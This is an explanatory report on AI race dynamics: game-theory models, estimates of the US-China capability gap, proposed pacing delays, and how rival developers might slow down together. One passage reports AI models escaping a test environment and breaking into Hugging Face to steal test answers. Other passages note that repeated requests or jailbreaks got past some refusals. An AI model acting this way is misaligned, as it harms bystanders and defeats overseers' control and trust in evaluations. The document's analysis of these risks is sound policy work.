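# Keeping less careful developers from taking the lead when others slow down: verification and cooperation in advanced AI

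## Why slowing down can hand the lead to less careful developers

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The companies and state projects that build such models are frontier developers, and in 2026 they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Building a new frontier model takes compute, algorithms, data and staff. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs the model. It comes from AI chips, processors made for these calculations, which developers run in large data centres. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into skill. Data is what the model learns from, such as text, code and records of models' own attempts at tasks. Staff are the researchers and engineers who decide what to try next.

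*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts how more compute and data have steadily improved models for at least a decade. The role of staff is now changing. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Researchers call the end point of this trend recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Each generation could then arrive faster than the one before, and a head start of a few months could grow into a very large gap.

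A pause halts the training of more capable models, or research towards them, while pacing slows the growth of capabilities without halting it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explicitly draws this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under the pacing he describes, companies keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them pursue the goals their developers intend) and build safeguards, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

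If only one developer pauses or paces its work, it slows only itself. Suppose it is six months ahead of its nearest follower and spends nine months on safety work before training anything stronger. A follower that keeps its speed catches up after six months and is three months ahead when the first developer resumes. If the follower cares less about safety, the delay has left the most dangerous work to a less careful developer. The careful developer has gained nine months of safety research, but nothing obliges the follower to use it. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts say this is why no single company can credibly slow down.

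Countries face a similar problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, a country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, no matter how much safer its own systems are.

This pressure can do damage even when no developer pauses. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how it works between companies. If one company cuts its safety spending to gain speed, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others cut too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier products.

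### Two games

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can describe this problem precisely. In this example, two developers, or two countries, each choose between waiting and racing. The numbers below are their payoffs, and higher is better.

| Game | Both wait | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
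| Trust dilemma | 4 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the rival waits, racing is worth 4 and waiting is worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by waiting. If the rival waits with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Racing is worth exactly 1 more at every value of *p*, so a developer will race even if its rival proves that it will wait.

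A penalty can make waiting the better choice. If a law or treaty takes 2 points from anyone who races, racing earns 2 points against a rival that waits and −1 against one that races, and waiting earns more in both cases. Any certain penalty above 1 point is enough. If inspectors catch only half of all violators, the penalty has to exceed 2 points to have the same average effect. Solving the prisoner's dilemma therefore requires evidence of violations as well as penalties.

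The trust dilemma, which many authors call the stag hunt, differs only in that each side does best when both wait. If *p* is the probability that the other side waits, waiting is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so waiting pays more once *p* passes one half. At 60%, waiting is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2; at 40%, waiting is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8. Both waiting and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side believes about the other. Evidence that each side is probably waiting is therefore enough to remove the other's reason to race, without any need for punishment.

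The more a developer stands to lose by waiting while the other side races, the more evidence it needs that the other side will wait too. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation easier, and one of them is low exposure, meaning that this loss is small. If the payoff for waiting while the other side races were −2 instead of the 0 in the table, a developer in the trust dilemma would need to be 75% confident that the other side will wait before waiting is the better choice. A country that expects to be at a rival's mercy if it guesses wrong will want far better evidence than a company that expects to lose some customers.

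Scholars disagree about which game describes AI. The case for racing usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) before arguing against that case. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, hold that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a trust dilemma, because its dangers fall on the winner too. The answer depends on how bad it would be to win alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, vary this in a model of two states where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. When the states are close together in the race and each considers catastrophe less bad than defeat, both race. As they come to see losing control as worse, the game can turn into a trust dilemma, and if they see it as bad enough, both pause voluntarily.

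They also find a region they call Subversion, in which the leader fears catastrophe and pauses while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. This is the central worry of the subject, and it can arise even when both parties are rational.

The payoffs above show why a careful developer races when paired with a careless one. Suppose the careful developer has the payoffs of the trust dilemma and the careless one has those of the prisoner's dilemma. The careless developer races whatever the other does. The careful one knows this and races too, since racing then gives it 1 and waiting gives it 0. More evidence about the careful developer's intentions changes neither decision. A reliable penalty on the careless developer for racing leads it to wait, and the careful one, now confident of that, waits as well.

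### A model of the race itself

The two games treat safety as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which each team chooses how much safety to give up. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster for everyone.

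Each team values building a successful AI itself at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that slightly reduces its safety gains a slightly better chance of winning, but also a slightly higher chance of disaster if it does win. The higher its enmity, the more it values the better chance of winning. The two effects balance when safety equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, with safety capped at 1. More teams and more enmity therefore lower safety. A wider range of capabilities raises it, because cutting corners seldom changes who wins when teams differ greatly in capability.

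If all teams know each other's capability, the leader sets its safety level to its margin over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. It chooses this level because the second team then no longer gains by undercutting it. With enmity at 1 and a margin of 0.3, the leader sets its safety at 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster when the maximum capability is 2:

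| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger rises down the table, as one would expect. It also rises from left to right, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The danger is lowest when teams know least, because a team that cannot tell whether its rival is close has no particular reason to take risks.

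The pattern has exceptions. Open information can be safer than private information where skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, enmity 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 67% when each team knows every team's capability and 78% when each knows only its own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win.

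### Whether knowledge of rivals counts against verification

Verification is any process that gives one party evidence on whether another is keeping an agreement. Inspectors might do harm if knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, and some evidence from real people points that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress but a higher private risk of a setback for anyone who won or tied. Participants who fell behind turned to the unsafe option, so information that shows developers they are losing could make them less careful.

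But the 2013 model contains no agreement to verify. Each team sets its safety level once, alone, and can't respond to what the others do. In the model, information about a rival's strength raises the danger, whereas an inspector of a slowdown mainly reports whether the rival has kept its word. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race, and note that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need.

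Information has a different effect when developers can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A shared disaster becomes possible once the stronger firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Only racing is stable when risk is low, only pacing is stable when risk is high, and both are stable in between. The longer firms can hide new capabilities before deployment, the harder pacing is to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other reacts. In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring turns the contest into a war of attrition.

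The 2013 result is a good argument against publishing capability rankings among rivals who have no agreement, but a weak one against checking an agreement. It still matters for how the checking is done, because an inspection that proves restraint may also reveal how capable a developer is. The engineering firm Amodo proposes a partial remedy in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026). The parties would agree on a few narrow claims that outsiders can test and keep everything else private. One such claim is that certain computers only run finished models and train no new ones. Some tension would remain, because a limit on capability itself is hard to check without learning about capability, which is exactly what Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to see.

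*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that reveals its own progress when it warns others of a dangerous capability, which may lead a rival to speed up. In the model, warnings still lower the overall risk of an accident if reducing that risk is the laboratory's only reward for giving them. Subsidizing warnings can remove this benefit, because laboratories then give them even when the rival's reaction does more harm than the warning prevents.

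### How the question reached practical policy in 2026

Until 2026 this was mostly a matter for theorists and campaigners. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Roussel and colleagues, but Amodei thought at the time that a pause made little sense. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so safety researchers would have had little to study during a pause.

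In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own testing.

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society may need the option to gain time, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to slow everyone down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow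 down yet.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later. He quotes one tally that puts them at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, and notes that Elon Musk's xAI was absent. Who signed mattered more than these percentages, since the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Opponents called it a step towards international tyranny or an attempt to increase profits. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, complained that the letter understated the danger.

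Amodei went further in September and called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the OpenAI incident showed a group of AI agents working together, in ways nobody had asked for, towards a goal nobody had set. With more capable agents, he feared, a similar failure could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on alignment. His plan has three steps:

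1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can verify safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

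The steps get harder as they involve more parties. Anthropic could take the first step alone, but the second requires rival companies to accept the same limits, and the third requires China's participation. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

### The case against slowing down

Many people think no slowdown is needed. Some doubt the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people supposedly cannot yet conceive of. Others expect AI to spread slowly however fast research advances, because even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

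In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms do better by racing if the danger is small enough. Suppose their profits grow by 10% a year when both race and by 5% when both pace themselves to the speed of safety research. Both then earn more by racing as long as the yearly risk of a disaster that ends their profits stays below 5%. Unlike in the two games above, an agreement to slow down would leave both firms worse off. But this calculation covers only the firms' own profits. A disaster would also harm people who own no shares in either firm, so the public should prefer pacing at a lower level of risk.

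Askell and colleagues explain why ordinary incentives may fail to keep AI safe, though they take seriously the argument that these incentives already work. Customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages, and drug companies compete to reach the market first without steadily lowering their safety standards. But buyers cannot judge how safe a complex AI model is, much of the harm would fall on people who bought nothing, and a large enough disaster would exceed any company's ability to pay. The OpenAI incident fits the second of these reasons, since the victim was a bystander.

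Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Axios attributes roughly 40% of the US stock market's value to expectations about AI, so a slowdown that disappoints investors would also hurt many people outside the AI industry.

The objection with the most political force concerns China. President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in 2025 that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke such a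 race. One company's investment plan does not establish what the Chinese state intends, but it also gives American officials little reason to rely on Chinese restraint.

Amodei accepts much of this objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Anthropic has likewise urged the US government to tighten controls on Chinese laboratories' access to compute, to lock in a democratic lead by 2028. Amodei wants a slowdown that fits within that lead. For a developer who reasons this way, the length of the lead determines how much caution is possible.

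## Measuring who is ahead, who is careful, and how long a leader can wait

A lead is the time, in months, that a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Evaluators can't measure this in advance, so they estimate it from past releases. They test the follower's newest model, find the leader's first model to reach the same level, and count the months between the two release dates. This count is a good forecast only if the follower advances from that level to the leader's present capability about as fast as the leader did.

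### Estimates of the gap in 2026

The research group Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). By this measure, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023.

Governments also test models. In the United States this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, followed in July. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. On its scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model succeeds half the time, the stronger one succeeds about 91% of the time.

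The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on cyberattacks specifically in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the models themselves. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access. The strongest open-weight models in these tests are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models overlaps heavily with the gap between China and the United States.

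| Comparison | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and the US frontier, general ability, June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and the US frontier, cyber tasks only | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
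| Open-weight and closed models, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |

The gap on cyber tasks has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI measured through most of 2025, but it may widen again. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only the models that came before them.

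The measured gap also depends on the counting method, because developers release models in steps. Suppose a Chinese model scores 100 in June, and the best American models scored 96 in December and 104 in April. The gap is six months if measured from the December model and two months if measured from the April model. A line drawn between the two American scores passes 100 in February, which makes the gap four months. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 describes these options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers fitting lines.

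News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3%. But a gap of a few points can represent many months of work. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% in CAISI's tests and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The best models already answer nearly all the science questions correctly, which leaves little room for a gap, and public questions can end up in training data.

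Reactions to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July, show how much the choice of test can affect opinion. The evaluator Arena ranked it above the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a lead of 6 to 12 months. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found the model "significantly below" the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. By late November the worry was that China was falling behind, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a Chinese lag of up to nine months.

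This evidence suggests a gap of four to nine months in late 2026, and seven is a reasonable working figure. The leading American companies are closer to one another. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's description of them as "rarely more than a few months apart", though this is an insider's impression that outsiders can't easily check.

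China also has many more followers than these figures suggest. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American frontier companies and a changing group of dozens in China. If one Chinese developer agreed to slow down, another could take its place.

### What release dates leave out

The largest omission is unreleased models. CAISI compares models that the public can use, but developers finish models well before they release them, and hold some back. Suppose an American developer releases a model seven months before a Chinese developer releases a comparable one. If the American developer held its model for three months before release and the Chinese developer held its model for one, the true gap would be nine months. If the American developer held its model for one month and the Chinese developer for six, the true gap would be two months.

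During a slowdown, a leader that delays its releases but continues its research will appear to lose ground in public tests while it keeps or extends its real lead. A rival watching those tests cannot tell whether the leader has slowed its research or only its releases. Outsiders cannot work this out from what went into the models either, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the code, the size or the amount of data behind them, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index.

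Compute gives some indication of who will be ahead later, since a developer needs chips before it can train a model. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

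Domestic chip production is a poor measure of what Chinese developers have, though, because they also use foreign chips, some of them smuggled. Nobody has a reliable way to convert a difference in chips into a lead in months. By The Next Web's figures, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in America and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, yet the best Chinese models were only months behind. Compute is more useful for judging whether a follower can keep up its pace than where it stands today.

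### Who the less careful developers are

Safety is harder to compare than capability, and the best tests cover only one part of it, which is whether a model helps people do harm. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI gave it, even when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software flaws without a stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

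UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused cyber tasks, but that repeating the request a few times got past the refusals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Open release also has benefits, including privacy for users and some kinds of safety research that need access to the weights. But these tests favor the American companies on misuse.

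Independent ratings cover more of what companies do. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked outside experts to grade eight companies on 35 indicators. Some of these concerned the companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D on its plans for keeping very powerful AI under control.

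Such an index rewards disclosure, so a company that takes precautions without publishing them will score badly. The grades are also a year old. Even so, two large American developers scored level with the Chinese ones, which is evidence against equating "less careful" with "Chinese".

China also regulates AI, in some respects more strictly than the United States does. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for publicly available services that can influence opinion. The measures deal largely with content, including political content, and exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they don't cover a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory.

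CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* also reports that Chinese researchers had more accepted papers on responsible AI than Americans in 2025, after trailing by 322 to 788 the year before. Paper counts are weak evidence of how careful developers are, since China publishes more AI research of every kind.

From this record, an American official who worries about terrorists or hackers can sincerely call Chinese developers the less careful side, while a Chinese official who worries about losing control of AI can just as sincerely say that of the Americans. OpenAI's models were behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies are also ahead, so they are likely to reach the most dangerous capabilities first.

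Neither government has settled the matter. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries racing on while voicing their own concerns. Neither is likely to sign an agreement that makes it admit to being the careless one, so workable terms have to bind both in the same way.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a leader slows to a fraction *r* of its old speed for *T* months, while its rival keeps its pace. The rival makes *T* months' worth of progress and the leader makes *rT*, so the lead shrinks by (1 − *r*)*T* months. A lead of *L* months therefore lasts *L*/(1 − *r*) months. At half speed, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months.

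| Starting lead | At three-quarters speed | At half speed | At a complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 28 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 14 months | 56 months | 28 months | 14 months |

A leader that slows down instead of stopping makes its lead last longer, but it doesn't gain any more delay. After 14 months at half speed, it has made seven months of progress, so it is seven months later than it would have been, the same delay as from a complete stop of seven months. To avoid falling behind, a leader can postpone its own arrival at a dangerous capability by at most the length of its lead. Slowing down does still give safety researchers newer models to study along the way.

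The extra year or two Amodei wants is longer than a seven-month lead, and two years is longer than any Chinese lag Epoch AI has recorded. The United States can get that much delay only if something slows China as well.

If the rival slows to a fraction *s* of its old speed, the lead lasts *L*/(*s* − *r*) months, provided *s* is greater than *r*. With the leader at half speed (*r* = 0.5) and the rival at 80% (*s* = 0.8), a seven-month lead lasts about 23 months and delays the leader's progress by nearly a year. Amodei accordingly combines pacing, talks with China and continued export controls (government limits on selling certain technology abroad).

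A rival can shorten the lead by copying. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training domestic rivals on the output of American models, a technique called distillation. If a rival gains *C* extra months of progress by distillation or theft, the lead lasts (*L* − *C*)/(1 − *r*) months. Three copied months cut the 14 months in the example to eight, because at half speed each copied month shortens the possible slowdown by two months. Theft of the weights of the leader's newest model may end the lead at once.

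A follower that relies on copying the leader may slow down when the leader does. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters is the one that would appear if the United States slowed. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from China's own compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes.

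Suppose China could keep up only 60% of its present speed on homegrown resources, and the United States closed every other route. If American industry then ran at half speed, it would lose a tenth of a month of its lead each month, and a seven-month lead would last almost six years. The real share is unknown, and no government is likely to close every route, but the example shows why a small change in the rival's speed can matter more than a large change in the starting lead. Copying can bring a follower close to the leader's level, but the follower needs its own research to pull ahead.

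The calculation also assumes the rival's speed stays constant, which is doubtful now that AI has begun to speed up AI research. If the rival's research became one and a half times as fast during the slowdown, a leader at half speed would lose a month of lead every month, and its seven-month lead would be gone in seven months.

Some people also doubt that the date when a rival catches up matters as much as this implies. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions Anthropic's assumption that the competition will be decided in a short window before 2028, and notes that Amodei earlier forecast 2026 or 2027. If no such window exists, a leader that falls behind for a few months can catch up again, but it may not be able to if recursive self-improvement turns small leads into very large ones.

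### The delays on offer

In his November essay, Amodei disclosed two delays that Anthropic had adopted voluntarily and proposed a longer one that the law would require. All three concern capability research or training, but they differ greatly in how much they slow that work.

After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that this delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. The proposed law would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and a government agency could lengthen that period. The law would also cover risk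 assessments and outside testing.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates what these delays would achieve. The figures below are the middle values of very wide ranges.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research comes later by | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work comes later by |
|---|---|---|
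| 14-day wait after every frontier model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continued. Work on new algorithms and better training methods doesn't have to wait for the next pretraining run, and the run can use the results when it starts.

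Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose rivals are at most a few months behind. The two judgments are compatible, because a company can lose customers, revenue and prestige from a six-week delay that has little effect on when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland's measure is more relevant for judging how much a delay improves safety.

The 14-day wait would use up little of a seven-month lead over China, about an eighth even by the later of the two milestones. The 60-to-90-day wait would use up half to 70% of the lead if China kept its pace. If the lead were only four months, the shortest that Epoch AI has recorded, the upper estimate of the delay would exceed it. These calculations assume that every American company keeps to the waiting period. Lifland's estimate for the legal wait is also on the high side because it applies the wait to every small improvement, whereas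 Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks the offer is absurdly small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. If all progress halted during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days. Häggström considers even this optimistic, because the point of no return may be fewer than six generations away.

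Häggström also objects that Amodei wants the longer wait only if competitors have to wait too. Häggström argues that a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do. This is persuasive if the company's own models are the main danger, or if its decision to stop would alarm governments into acting. If competitors would build equally dangerous models a few months later and nobody else reacted, the company would have gained everyone a few months and given up its influence over what followed.

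Lifland objects to the plan as a whole. The AI Futures Project does not believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. It thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. It therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It says the United States should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

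Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and is not a fixed chance of disaster. On that view, even a little extra time is valuable now that there are models worth studying. He adds that delay also has a downside, because AI might help to cure diseases, and that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

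On China, he argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

The arithmetic supports Amodei's view that the United States can wait 14 days, and probably 60, without losing its lead. It gives much less support to the view that an American slowdown alone could be enough. Even Amodei's own figure of a year or two depends on slower progress in China, and Lifland's many years would depend on China keeping an agreement. The remaining dispute is over how long alignment research will take, which nobody has measured.

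### What companies may do when a rival does not follow

Company frameworks already contain rules for what happens when a competitor is less careful. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to delaying development and deployment as needed if it is ahead and lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The delay lasts until Anthropic has such an argument or has used up its lead. A two-month lead would therefore allow it to stop completely for two months or work at half speed for four.

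OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company lower its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not add meaningfully to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

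Each clause is reasonable from the company's own point of view. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, strict safeguards on a second such model protect fewer people, and the careful company may lose customers. But when several companies have such clauses, one careless release can lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless developer's limits how far the standard falls but does not prevent the fall.

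Each company also decides for itself when its clause applies, and it knows as little about its rivals' unreleased work as any other outsider. A company that wrongly believes a competitor has caught up may end a delay months too early. Outside evaluators with access to both companies could correct that mistake. If the companies were bound to the same safeguards, the clauses would seldom apply.

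## Getting rival companies in one country to slow down together

American developers could slow down together through one of four arrangements, listed from weakest to strongest: parallel pledges, a government-brokered accord, an agreement exempted from competition law, or a binding law. Each needs a way to deal with companies that refuse to join and companies that join but secretly cheat.

### Parallel pledges

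A company can make a pledge alone and immediately, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. Amodei expects good practices to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic for one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

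Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but objects that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to join the race to superintelligence as well as to do better safety work. Amodei's evidence is also an insider's account of hiring. Rivals may readily copy a practice that requires little sacrifice, such as publishing a safety policy, but losing a few recruits is unlikely to make a company accept the much greater sacrifice of a long delay.

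A pledge does not bind a company that refuses to make it, and one refusal can lead others to abandon theirs. The research group Forethought proposes a voluntary speed limit in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*. Each company would work out how fast it could safely advance with its current procedures and commit to going no faster. But the commitment would lapse if keeping it made the company fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Like the clauses in existing company frameworks, this exception means one careless company can release all the others from their commitments.

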